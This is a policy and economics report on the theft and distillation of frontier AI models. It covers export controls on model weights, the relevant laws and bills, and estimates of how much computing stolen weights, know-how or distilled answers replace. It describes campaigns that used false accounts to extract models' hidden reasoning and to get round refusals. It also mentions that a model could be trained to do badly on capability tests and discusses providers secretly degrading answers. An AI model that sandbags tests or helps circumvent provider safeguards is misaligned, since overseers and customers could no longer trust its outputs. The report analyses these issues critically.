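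Hiding a model's reasoning protects the most valuable part of an answer. Google's systems usually show customers only a summary of Gemini's intermediate steps, and the 100,000-prompt campaign tried to extract the full steps. But a model can also write out a plausible chain of steps for an answer it has already given, and Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude to do this on a large scale. These reconstructed steps may differ from the ones the model took, but they can still be good training material. Hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for honest users to see where an answer went wrong.

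The agencies' most contentious advice is to alter the answers. A company can vary its wording, shorten the reasoning or quietly send a suspected distiller to a weaker model, so that the student model learns less. Google says it has defences that reduce a student model's performance, and Anthropic is developing some that should not affect legitimate customers. Distillers can test for altered answers, and the agencies say the campaigns already include "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" to detect when answers get worse.

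Secretly changing answers is also harder to justify than closing an account. Because of the false alarms in the example above, most people who received weaker answers would be paying customers who had done nothing wrong, and they would not know their answers had been changed. A programmer might then release faulty software. A company can reduce that danger by acting only on confirmed cases, but the distiller can collect good answers until the company is sure. No company can make its answers useless for training while keeping them useful to customers, because a clear and correct explanation helps train a student model for the same reason that it helps a person.

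## The export control on model weights and the laws that remain

From January 2025 to November 2026, American export regulations formally covered the weights of the most advanced closed AI models, but the government never enforced that control and has not replaced it. Stealing weights or secret know-how is still a crime. It is doubtful that distillation is a crime, and no proposal to punish it is known to have become law by early December 2026.

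### What classification 4E091 covered

The control was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days in office. Its text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), mainly concerns chips but also created classification 4E091 for model weights. A model fell under 4E091 if its weights were unpublished and its developer had trained it with at least 10²⁶ operations, including later tuning. That threshold is about 17 times the compute used in the example training run described at the beginning, and reaching it would take about 33,000 H100s 87 days.

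Sending such weights to any other country required a licence. BIS would presume approval for 18 places it considered low-risk, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, and denial for the rest. Companies with headquarters in one of those 18 places or in the United States usually did not have to apply. They could keep the weights there or in most other countries, but not in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo. In return, the exporter had to ensure that the recipient had taken specific security measures against diversion. BIS gave companies until 15 January 2026 to meet those requirements.

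The control also covered models that foreign companies trained abroad. The United States already claimed authority over some foreign goods made with American technology, and BIS extended this to AI by treating a data centre as a factory, the controlled chips as its machinery and the weights as its product.

The rule exempted open weights, as well as modified versions of them if the extra training stayed below a limit of at least 2 × 10²⁵ operations. BIS thought that open models helped small companies and safety researchers, and that the best of them were weaker than the best closed ones. A closed model less capable than the best open model needed no licence either. The rule placed no new restriction on using a model over the internet, so it did nothing about distillation.

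### Why BIS treated weights like chips

BIS reasoned that a country under chip controls can often find publicly or work out a model's basic design and supporting code, but cannot produce an advanced model's weights without thousands of advanced chips. The weights are therefore the result of computing done on chips that the United States refuses to sell. The 33,000 H100s in the example have more than 40 times the computing power that the November 2026 rule lets a foreign data centre offer Chinese companies without a licence. The model they produce could fit on a portable drive.

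BIS considered the risk of diversion even greater for weights than for chips. A chip smuggler has to deceive a supplier, buy the chips and ship them for every batch, but a single stolen copy of the weights can be copied for any number of users.

BIS accepted that American developers might need to store model weights in foreign data centres to give customers there good service. It wanted to decide which data centres could hold the weights and how well they had to guard them.

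### A thief does not apply for a licence

An export licence requirement stops only people who would apply for a licence. Ding, who copied Google's files in California, would not have applied for one, and neither would the intruders who got into OpenAI and Anthropic over the internet.

The control could still have made theft harder by keeping copies out of badly protected data centres. The break-ins at Fireworks AI show why that matters, although the models there were probably too small to fall under the rule.

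The export control on model weights could also have helped prosecutors. Sending a file abroad counts as an export, so an engineer who knowingly took controlled weights to China without a licence would have broken export law whether or not he meant to benefit the Chinese government. The espionage case against Ding failed on that question of intent.

These benefits would have been limited, because the security conditions applied only to weights that left the country. Laboratories keep many of their most valuable copies in the United States, and the rule did not require them to protect those any better. It also did little to prevent theft by insiders. American export law often treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, but BIS waived this for people employed by companies with headquarters in the United States or the 18 favoured places. Laboratories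 therefore did not have to apply for licences for many of their researchers, and were left to manage the risk of theft by employees on their own.

### Training compute as a measure of capability

BIS called the number of training operations a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and promised to consider better measures. Models trained with more computing power tend to perform better. Developers also set a computing budget before training, so they would know early whether they were likely to need a licence.

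Training compute becomes a worse proxy for a model's capability as methods improve. If a laboratory finds a way to train equally good models with a third of the operations, it can match an earlier 10²⁶-operation model with about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations and export the result freely. Distillation can also lower the count. An inefficient developer, however, could cross the threshold with a mediocre model.

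The exemption for closed models weaker than the best open one partly corrected for this, because it depended on what models could do. But it could only remove models from the control, so a very capable model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would still have been uncontrolled. The exemption also meant that if a Chinese developer had distilled an American model and published the weights, American companies could have exported their own closed models up to that level without a licence.

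A threshold based on test scores would track capability more closely, but the score depends on how the tester runs the model, and a developer could train a model to do badly on the test. Counting operations was a defensible way to decide which models to examine more closely, but it would probably have needed frequent revision if it were the only criterion for whether a model was dangerous enough to control.

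### How the control ended

Exporters were due to start complying with the Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025. That month BIS, by then under the Trump administration, announced that it would not enforce the rule. It also said it would issue a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The government retitled the rule's entry in its regulatory agenda "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion" (Federal Register, 2025).

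BIS did not formally rescind the Diffusion Rule until 18 months later, in its November 2026 rule on remote access to chips. In that rule, BIS noted that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", as The Vanguard USA (2026) reports, so no practical experience shows whether the control on weights would have worked.

BIS did not replace the control on model weights. The National Law Review (2026) lists what the bureau removed, including the control itself (4E091), its extension to models trained abroad and the licence exception that contained the security conditions. The controls that BIS kept or added concern chips, servers, data centres and the technology behind them. An American company can now send unpublished weights to most countries without a licence. It would probably still need one to send them to a company on the Entity List, because a listing can cover everything that falls under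 the export regulations.

### What the remaining laws can reach

Without an export control on weights, the government and the laboratories have to rely on laws and contracts that were not written with AI models in mind.

| Tool | Stealing weights | Taking know-how | Distilling answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trade-secret crimes | Good fit | Good fit for secret documents, poor fit for an engineer's general skills | Doubtful |
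| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Covers intruders, but hardly insiders with permission | Same | Arguable if false accounts got round a block |
| Protecting American Intellectual Property Act | Covers foreign thieves and those who knowingly benefit | Same, if the know-how is a trade secret | Doubtful |
| Entity List | Available without a trial | Available without a trial | Available, but does not stop the questions |
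| Contract terms | Bind employees and suppliers, not intruders | Same | Usually a clear breach, though often by a reseller |

Weights fit trade-secret law well because they are valuable, secret and closely guarded. Know-how fits too when it is in documents, as the seven theft convictions in the Ding case show. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who enter a computer system without permission. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that someone who is allowed to open a file does not break the Act merely by misusing the file, so the law suits a case like SweetSpecter's better than one like Ding's. A suspect charged under either law who stays in China will probably never face an American court.

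The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 avoids that problem by using sanctions. It applies to foreign people and companies that knowingly take part in, or benefit from, significant theft of American trade secrets, if the theft threatens national security or the economy. A company that knowingly used a stolen model could therefore face sanctions even if somebody else had stolen it. The president can impose sanctions without a conviction, but what was stolen must still be a trade secret.

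The Entity List is easier to use because officials can add a company, as they did Megaspeed, without proving anything in court. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which argues for sanctions, points out that listing DeepSeek, for instance, would override the policy that lets Chinese companies apply for H200 chips. Losing that legal supply could be a real punishment for a developer that copies American models because it is short of chips.

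But a listed company can rent chips through intermediaries or set up a subsidiary that is not on the list. Just Security cites cases in which companies set up such subsidiaries within weeks. BIS wrote a rule to close that gap by automatically covering subsidiaries at least half owned by a listed company, but the United States suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China.

A listing also does not stop a company from obtaining a model's answers. BIS listed Zhipu AI, the company behind Z.AI, in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. The American agencies accuse Z.AI of having distilled American models since then, which it could have done through resellers' accounts. The listing also gave it another reason to look for substitutes for American chips.

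Contracts are the fastest remedy, since a laboratory can close an account the same day without going to court. But they bind only the people who agreed to them. If a reseller opened the account and passed the model's answers to a Chinese developer, the developer may never have accepted the laboratory's terms, and a judgment against a reseller who used a false name is of little use.

### Why distillation fits trade-secret law badly

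A distiller obtains answers that the company sells to its customers, but never sees the secret weights and training methods that produced them. The student model learns to behave like its teacher, much as a manufacturer learns from buying a rival's machine and studying how it performs. American trade-secret law expressly allows such reverse engineering.

Prosecutors could point out that the law counts misrepresentation as an improper way to acquire a secret, and that the campaigns Anthropic described relied on false accounts. They could also point out that a collection can be secret even if its parts are not. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that using a bot to copy millions of insurance quotes from a public website could be improper, even though anyone was free to look up a single quote. But Compulife's quotes came from an existing database, and the copying reproduced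 part of it. A language model writes most of its answers on request, so it is harder to say what existing secret the distiller has copied.

A company would probably have the strongest case over reasoning that it hides from its customers. If a distiller tricked the model into outputting that reasoning, the company could at least point to particular information it had tried to keep secret.

Just Security calls the status of model answers a "novel question" and treats it as a reason not to start with the 2022 Act. It suggests that a charge of unauthorised computer access might fit better because of the false accounts. That is also uncertain, because the companies let anyone who passes their checks open an account, and a court might see a lie on the registration form as only a breach of contract.

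Congress could settle the matter with a new law. In May 2025, Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, proposed that Congress criminalize deliberate distillation in breach of a company's terms of service. But this would let private companies change what is criminal by rewriting their terms. If a student used a chatbot's answers to train a small model for a university course, whether that was a crime might then depend on which company's chatbot the student used.

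### The April memo and the threat of sanctions

In a White House memo to the heads of federal agencies on 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios promised that the government would share intelligence on distillation campaigns with American AI companies and help them develop defences, Axios reports. The memo imposed no penalty. The government partly kept that promise with the September advisory, which described the campaigns' methods and recommended countermeasures.

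Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). In September, CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* quoted a post by him saying that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table" when covert, industrial-scale distillation crosses "the line into IP theft". He did not explain where that line was. As of early December, the government is not known to have sanctioned any of the six companies in the advisory for distillation.

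A 1977 law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, lets the president declare a national emergency over a foreign threat and then restrict dealings with the people responsible, without the government having to prove theft in court. Just Security proposes starting with Entity List designations and then using the 1977 law to stop American cloud companies from renting computing power for training to the listed laboratories. The president could also sanction individual engineers and the resellers who run the false accounts. He would freeze the laboratories' American assets and cut them off from nearly all business with Americans only if the campaigns continued.

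Imposing measures step by step gives the companies a reason to stop, because the government can still impose harsher ones if they continue. But this works only if the government can tell whether they have stopped, and a company that distilled more carefully would look much the same from outside as one that had given up.

### The bills in Congress

The main proposal in the House of Representatives is H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the Republican Bill Huizenga introduced on 15 April 2026. According to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, it would order the government to assess foreign attempts to copy closed American models and to publish a list of "AI Model Extraction Attackers". It would also authorise sanctions and Entity List designations against them. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reported that the House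 Foreign Affairs Committee planned to consider the bill in April. There is no public sign that it has become law.

The government can already list companies and, after declaring an emergency, impose sanctions. The bill would mainly add political pressure to use those powers, and a public list would force officials to decide which companies they could accuse by name.

The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, supports the bill but wants Congress to distinguish fraudulent extraction from distillation of models that a customer has lawfully bought or licensed. It says some commercial models refuse up to 98 per cent of operationally relevant military questions, so American government agencies are under pressure to use distillation to get around the refusals. A law that treated all distillation as an attack would cause problems for those agencies.

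In the Senate, the Republican Bill Hagerty and the Democrat Andy Kim introduced the BLADE Act on 5 August with two other senators. The Office of Senator Bill Hagerty's *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026) describes much the same combination of public naming, export controls and financial sanctions. The senators say the attacks typically involve circumventing technical controls, using false or unauthorised credentials and breaching the terms of use. This description is closer to the distinction that the Center for Data Innovation wants.

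Supporters of such measures hoped to get them into the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for decades. FDD Action's *NDAA AI Export Controls Coalition Letter* (2026) included H.R. 8283 among its requests in June. The Senate's version of the bill stalled in July, when a vote to begin debating it failed 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed, according to Mondaq's *Senate NDAA Provision Seeks To Restrict Defense Industry Stock Buybacks, Shareholder Dividends* (2026). Leaders of the two chambers kept negotiating.

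Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by 4 December the negotiators had agreed to attach three bills on chips. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's Blackwell series for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips, and the Match Act would press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment. Eastland mentions neither distillation bill. Tim Scott, one of BLADE's sponsors, was the last senator whose approval the three chip bills needed, so he was in a good position to ask for BLADE to be attached too. A report about Nvidia might have left it out, and the negotiators had not yet published the final text.

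Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. If Congress passes only the chip bills, it will make computing power scarcer in China and stolen models more valuable there, without adding any protection for the models.

### China's threatened countermeasures

In September, China's Commerce Ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" over distillation, according to AP, but did not say what they would be. Beijing could do little to OpenAI or Anthropic directly, because they have hardly any business in China.

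Just Security expects that China would respond to sanctions by restricting exports of critical minerals, as it has done before. The United States has almost no capacity of its own to separate heavy rare earths, which manufacturers need for powerful magnets and other products. A dispute over AI models could therefore harm carmakers and defence companies. This risk gives Washington a reason to prefer warnings and advisories to sanctions, and Chinese developers may well expect it to do so.

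## How much computing each kind of theft replaces

A thief who takes a frontier model's weights avoids a training run that would take a developer with few chips decades. Stolen know-how reduces the computing needed for every later run, and a six-month lead in methods is probably equivalent to having about twice as many chips. The answers that Chinese developers allegedly collected from American models cost very little and replace part of the tuning, but not the main training run. The figures behind these estimates are uncertain, especially for know-how, and the gain is smaller wherever a developer could have obtained the same thing legally.

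### The training run behind a stolen model

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, its leading model of 2025. Assuming, as in the earlier examples, that each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 100,000 H100s would take 5 × 10²⁶ / (10⁵ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days. The same run would take about 53 years on 750 chips, roughly the number a foreign data centre can now offer Chinese companies without a licence. Either way, it would use almost 350 million chip-hours, which would cost about $1 billion at $3 per chip-hour.

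A thief skips all of this, along with the experiments and failed runs that came before. A developer with 100,000 chips could then use all of them for something else for 145 days. A small developer saves much less than 53 years of computing, because no developer would start a run that long. It would have trained a smaller model or downloaded an open one, so the theft frees only the chips it would have used for that.

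### Running the copy

For each token, a model performs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each weight it uses. Many large models use only some of their weights for any one token. Suppose the stolen model has a trillion weights and uses 100 billion of them for each token. Each token then takes 2 × 10¹¹ operations. Chips are usually less efficient at inference than in training because they spend much of their time fetching weights from memory. If an H100 manages 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, it can process 500 tokens a second, or about 43 million a day.

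| Use of the stolen model | Tokens a day | H100s needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 analysts, each using a million tokens | 1 billion | 23 |
| 32,000 programmers, each using a million tokens | 32 billion | About 750 |
| 100 million customers, each using 10,000 tokens | 1 trillion | About 23,000 |

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding a terabyte of weights takes at least 13 chips, even for a single user. An intelligence agency could serve its 1,000 analysts with three eight-chip servers. A company with 100 million customers would need a thousand times as many chips, and after about 21 months it would have used as many chip-hours for inference as xAI used to train Grok 4. If the model writes ten times as many intermediate steps before answering, it needs ten times as many chips.

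A developer under export controls can combine small clusters, older chips and Chinese processors for inference, even though they would be hard to use together in a training run, because separate groups of chips can answer different customers without exchanging results.

### How soon the copy ages

A stolen model stays as it was when it was stolen unless the thief trains it further, while competing models improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that training compute for the largest models grows about five times a year, and cites an estimate that methods become two to six times more efficient each year. The effective compute behind the best models therefore grows 15 times a year if efficiency triples (5 × 3), and 30 times if efficiency grows sixfold (5 × 6).

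Instead of stealing a model, a thief could download an open-weight one for free, and those models keep improving. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in July 2026. A copy stolen on the day of release would keep its advantage for roughly that long. The 231-day transfer described earlier, in which a laboratory limits outgoing data to 50 kilobytes a second, takes about seven and a half months, so the thief would end up with a model little better than the free ones. With compression, the transfer takes 33 days and most of the advantage remains.

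The gap may now be widening. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Mozilla put open-weight models three to six months behind in September, and that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of the new chip rules and better defences against distillation. If that happens, a stolen American model would stay useful longer.

### Know-how multiplies the chips a developer has

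Stolen know-how raises a developer's effective compute by reducing the computing needed for a given capability. If efficiency grows by a factor of *g* each year, a lead of *t* years is worth having *g*ᵗ times as many chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example in which efficiency triples each year, so a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need only about 1,000 in 2024.

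A six-month lead is then worth √3 ≈ 1.7 times the chips if the yearly gain is threefold, and √6 ≈ 2.4 times if it is sixfold. If a developer with 20,000 chips acquired the whole lead, it could work as if it had about 35,000 chips in the first case or 49,000 in the second.

Few thieves would get the whole lead. Suppose it consists of ten equal improvements that together multiply efficiency by 2.4. Stealing the document that describes one of them would add about 9 per cent, the equivalent of 1,800 extra chips. Similarly, if designs like those Ding copied raised the useful share of a chip's peak speed from 40 to 50 per cent, the developer would get a quarter more computing from the same hardware.

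The gain also lasts only until the thief would have learned the method anyway. A spy who reads a laboratory's messages once may gain six months of progress, but six months later the laboratory will have made new progress that the spy does not know about. An intruder who stays in the network can keep learning the laboratory's new methods, so one long intrusion may be worth far more than several short ones.

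### Why estimates of efficiency growth differ

Researchers disagree widely about *g*, and the disagreement changes the value of stolen know-how more than any other assumption.

Anson Ho of Epoch AI led an analysis in 2024 that put the growth at about 2.8 times a year, from hundreds of language models released between 2012 and 2023. A later estimate is higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first combined 179 models' scores on 38 tests into a single measure of capability. They then assumed that capability follows the formula

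C = k ln F + b

where F is training compute, k is how much extra computing helps, and b is the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because each generation came in several sizes trained with the same recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

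The result depends heavily on k. With the value from Llama 2 alone, the same method gives a factor of about four a year, and with Llama 3.1 it gives about twenty. Ho and his co-authors put the plausible range at one to fifty. They left out distilled models, so the estimate should include little of the gain from copying a competitor's answers.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested individual methods by training small models with and without them. The 2024 analysis implied a total gain of 22,000 times over eleven years, but the methods they tested accounted for less than ten times at small scale. Most of the missing gain seemed to come from methods that help more as training runs get larger. The most important was the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced the older LSTM. They extrapolated to the large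 runs of 2023 and estimated a total gain of 3,360 times, or about 2.1 times a year. This is a long extrapolation, because their own models had at most 29 million weights.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found even slower growth. Patel and Han took one public training recipe and one public dataset for each stage between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on different combinations. Better data reduced the computing needed by a factor of 12 and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it by a factor of about 1.57 a year. The largest run used 10¹⁹ operations, 50 million times fewer than Grok 4's, so methods that matter mainly in large runs would hardly show up. The experiment also leaves out all unpublished methods, which are what a thief would be looking for.

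If data matters more than model design, a laboratory's most valuable secrets may be the programs that choose and clean its training text. Those programs would probably fit on any portable drive. The text itself takes up far more space. Ten trillion tokens, at about four bytes each, take up 40 terabytes, forty times as much as a trillion-weight model.

At the high end, Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is ten times a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between two and fifty. This includes the tuning after the main training run, which the other estimates largely miss. He found published estimates ranging from 1.1 to 300 times. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about four in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Several estimates are close to three or four, but that essay warns against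 being reassured by this, because some measure the cost of training a model and others the cost of running one.

| Estimate | Growth a year | Value of a six-month lead, in chips | Lead needed to equal ten times the chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patel and Han | 1.57 | 1.3 times | 5.1 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | 1.4 times | 3.1 years |
| Ho's 2024 analysis | 2.8 | 1.7 times | 2.2 years |
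| Amodei's guess | 4 | 2.0 times | 1.7 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 2.4 times | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 | 3.2 times | 1 year |

A reasonable middle estimate is that a six-month lead is worth a doubling of computing. The two lowest estimates come from very small models and leave out most recent secrets. The highest is one researcher's guess, which he says might change from day to day.

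### Aschenbrenner's estimate

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose memo warned OpenAI's board about Chinese spies, later gave a much higher estimate of what the laboratories' secrets are worth. In *Situational Awareness*, his June 2024 essay series, he argued that if American laboratories could keep their methods secret, the advantage could be worth 10 to 100 times the computing power. He assumed that efficiency grows by a factor of about 3.2 a year, so a tenfold advantage requires a two-year lead and a hundredfold advantage requires a four-year lead.

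No gap of that size is visible between American and Chinese models. Just Security puts the average lag since 2023 at about seven months. At Aschenbrenner's rate, that is worth about twice the chips. Even this may exaggerate the difference in know-how, since Chinese developers also have fewer chips. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that puts the American share of the world's high-end AI computing at about 74 per cent and China's at 14 per cent, a ratio of 5.3. If the effective compute of frontier models grows 15-fold a year, a seven-month lag corresponds to a factor of 4.9, so the difference in chips could account for the whole lag. At thirtyfold growth the factor is 7.3, which would leave American methods only about 1.4 times as efficient as Chinese ones.

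This comparison is crude because national totals include chips that never train a frontier model and leave out those that Chinese companies rent abroad. It also cannot refute Aschenbrenner, who believed that secrets were already leaking. If he was right, the American lead is small partly because of those leaks.

A single breakthrough can be worth as much as he suggested, for a while. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, was equivalent to ten times the computing in the main training run. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek, which says it did not copy OpenAI's reasoning examples, released R1 four months later. A thief who learned the method early in its development might have gained a year or more, but one who stole it the week before o1's release would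 have gained only a few months over DeepSeek.

Aschenbrenner's lower figure is therefore plausible for a thief who repeatedly obtains a laboratory's most important discoveries before anyone else makes them. To reach the hundredfold figure, the thief would have to obtain several such discoveries at once or steal from a laboratory with a far longer lead than any is known to have had.

### What 28.8 million answers replace

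Anthropic attributes 28.8 million exchanges with Claude to operators linked to Alibaba. If each answer had 2,000 tokens, the campaign collected about 58 billion tokens. These would have cost about $1.4 million at the list price of $25 per million tokens, and probably less through shared subscriptions. The training run in the Grok 4 example costs about 700 times as much.

The $1.4 million was not enough to get Alibaba a frontier model, because a student model needs its own main run on trillions of tokens of other text before it can learn much from the answers. The 58 billion tokens are about 0.6 per cent of the ten trillion in the example training run at the beginning. A student model that uses 100 billion weights per token could train on them once in 6 × 10¹¹ × 5.8 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 3.5 × 10²² operations, which would take about 12 hours on 2,000 H100s.

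Distillation saves computing mainly by replacing the search for good answers. Without a teacher model, a developer can let its own model attempt each problem many times and train it on the attempts that succeed. Suppose the model succeeds once in 100 attempts. To collect 28.8 million correct solutions of 2,000 tokens each, it would have to write 5.8 trillion tokens. At 500 tokens a second per chip, this would take 2,000 H100s about 67 days. If the model succeeded half the time, it would take only about 32 hours. The teacher's answers are most valuable for problems the student can barely solve, provided it is good enough to learn from the solutions.

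Some demonstrations of distillation show a much larger saving. Epoch AI describes DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with about 3 per cent of the training compute. But DistilBERT's developers built it partly from the teacher's weights, so it is a better guide to what a thief could do with stolen weights than to what a distillation campaign can achieve.

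Moonshot's spending suggests that Claude's answers and chips serve different purposes. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by September Anthropic had linked more than 23 million exchanges to the company, which would have cost about $1.2 million on the same assumptions. Moonshot had also agreed to rent Nvidia's B300 chips in Indonesia for $150 million, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026). It reportedly offered to pay about half in advance, when the usual share is around 15 per cent. At late October's price of $7.72 an hour, and if a B300 does the work of 2.3 H100s, $150 million would buy about 6 × 10²⁵ useful operations, ten times the example training run. Moonshot is unlikely to have offered such terms for chips if it could get most of what it needed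 from Claude's answers.

Moonshot gave up the Indonesian deal after the United States restricted remote access to chips.

### The delays at Z.AI and Moonshot

In late November 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese developers were losing access to both distilled answers and rented chips. These losses are the nearest thing to a test of how much each is worth, but they came so close together that their effects are hard to separate.

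Two people told Reuters that Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but had not done so by the 26th (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). One of them blamed the delay partly on American companies' better safeguards against distillation, and thought the new chip rule could postpone the release to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Constantin writes that a person familiar with Moonshot said the safeguards had slowed the company's work and that it had begun to distil models from Google and Meta instead.

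Moonshot normally releases a major model about every six months. It expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, which would delay Kimi K4, the successor to its current flagship, until around mid-2027.

The chip rule took effect only on 19 November, and the delay was already apparent a week later, so the rule can explain little of it. Losing access to distilled answers could explain the delay, but so could ordinary engineering trouble with a model of about three trillion weights. The longer delays are forecasts of what will happen without the chips, and Moonshot's forecast assumes that it loses all of its access abroad.

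Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA that he expects measures against distillation to affect the tuning of intermediate releases in the near term, and limits on remote computing to affect the large training runs behind flagship models (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026). This agrees with the calculations above, since 58 billion tokens of answers can help tune a model but cannot replace a training run of 10²⁵ operations or more.

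The evidence for the delays is thin. Reuters relied on anonymous sources, and only one person attributed Z.AI's delay to the safeguards. Someone close to a Chinese developer might find it convenient to blame American measures for a late model. Z.AI, Moonshot, Google and Meta did not immediately respond to Reuters. The accounts by VOA, Constantin and Tom's Hardware draw on the same Reuters report, so they don't confirm it independently.

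The forecast in Tom's Hardware allows a rough estimate of how much computing distillation has replaced. If Chinese models fell from six months behind to nine, the extra three months would equal a factor of 2.0 to 2.3 in effective compute, assuming it grows 15- to 30-fold a year. If they fell from three months behind to nine, the factor would be about 4 to 5.5. Both estimates are probably too high for distillation alone, because the forecast also counts the loss of chips.

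Others think distillation explains rather little of the progress so far. Uren quotes Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, who wrote that the performance of Moonshot's Kimi K3 can't "be explained away by distillation". OpenAI accuses Moonshot of distilling its models, so Ball had no obvious reason to play the practice down. Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter, also thinks the effect of distillation is overstated and that changes in how developers train models are making it less important. Moonshot attributes K3's improvement to a new architecture and denies that it came from distillation.

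### Skill and scale

The calculation for know-how assumes that a thief can use a stolen method as well as the people who invented it. Engineers never write down much of what they know, such as which warning signs in a training run matter and which settings need changing when a model grows. Patel and Han, for example, had to find a suitable learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the weights, for every recipe except one, whose developers had published the right settings for small models. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to train larger models with one older technique, although other researchers had made it work almost as well as its modern replacement by choosing different settings. Someone who stole only a description of that technique might fail to make it work and conclude that it was useless.

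This is a good reason to discount a remark overheard in a meeting or a diagram on a slide. It applies less to code, which usually contains the settings, and hardly at all to weights. Chinese laboratories also have experienced engineers who can fill in much of what a document leaves out, so learning that a method works may give them half of what they need.

A more serious difficulty is that a stolen method may save less computing in smaller training runs. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, as Epoch AI reports them, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM in a run of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient in one of 3 × 10¹⁶, so 30 times the computing roughly quadrupled the advantage. If a stolen method followed the same pattern and was equivalent to having ten times as many chips in a run the size of Grok 4's, it would be equivalent to having only about twice as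 many in a run of 10²⁵ operations, which 2,000 H100s could complete in 145 days. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that large developers have gained more than small ones from better methods.

Most methods probably depend on scale much less than that. The same experiments found almost no such effect for the changes that engineers made to the Transformer after 2017. Where the effect is strong, though, a developer with few chips may have an additional reason to steal, because it would have trouble identifying in small runs a method that helps only in large ones. With stolen results from a large cluster, the developer could learn which methods to keep without running tests that it lacks the chips for.

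### What a developer can get legally

A theft replaces computing only to the extent that the thief had no legal way to get the same result. Suppose a laboratory is six months ahead, but its competitors would have discovered its method in two months. Stealing the method gains them only those two months. If efficiency triples every year, that is equivalent to having 1.2 times as many chips, while a six-month gain would be equivalent to having 1.7 times as many.

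For a long time, the most valuable methods were published openly, so nobody had to steal them. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, two changes account for 88 per cent of the gain in efficiency up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale: the Transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of data it learns from, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022. Leading laboratories now publish much less about how they train their models, so papers are a poorer substitute for stealing the newest methods. Hiring people who know those methods still works, and open-weight models can supply a starting point for further training.

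Chinese developers also make their own advances. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which it based on an existing model with 750 billion weights. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion weights. If this is even partly right, Z.AI has saved a good deal of computing through its own research while waiting to finish GLM-5.5.

Chinese chips could eventually do more than any stolen method to make up for the missing American ones. Z.AI has switched on part of a data centre that runs on Chinese chips, and both it and DeepSeek are working with Huawei on training systems. Moonshot, which trains on rented chips abroad, is looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough computing for training. He called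 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers. If they can't, stolen weights would still give a Chinese developer a finished model, but the developer would have few chips for using stolen know-how or training a successor.
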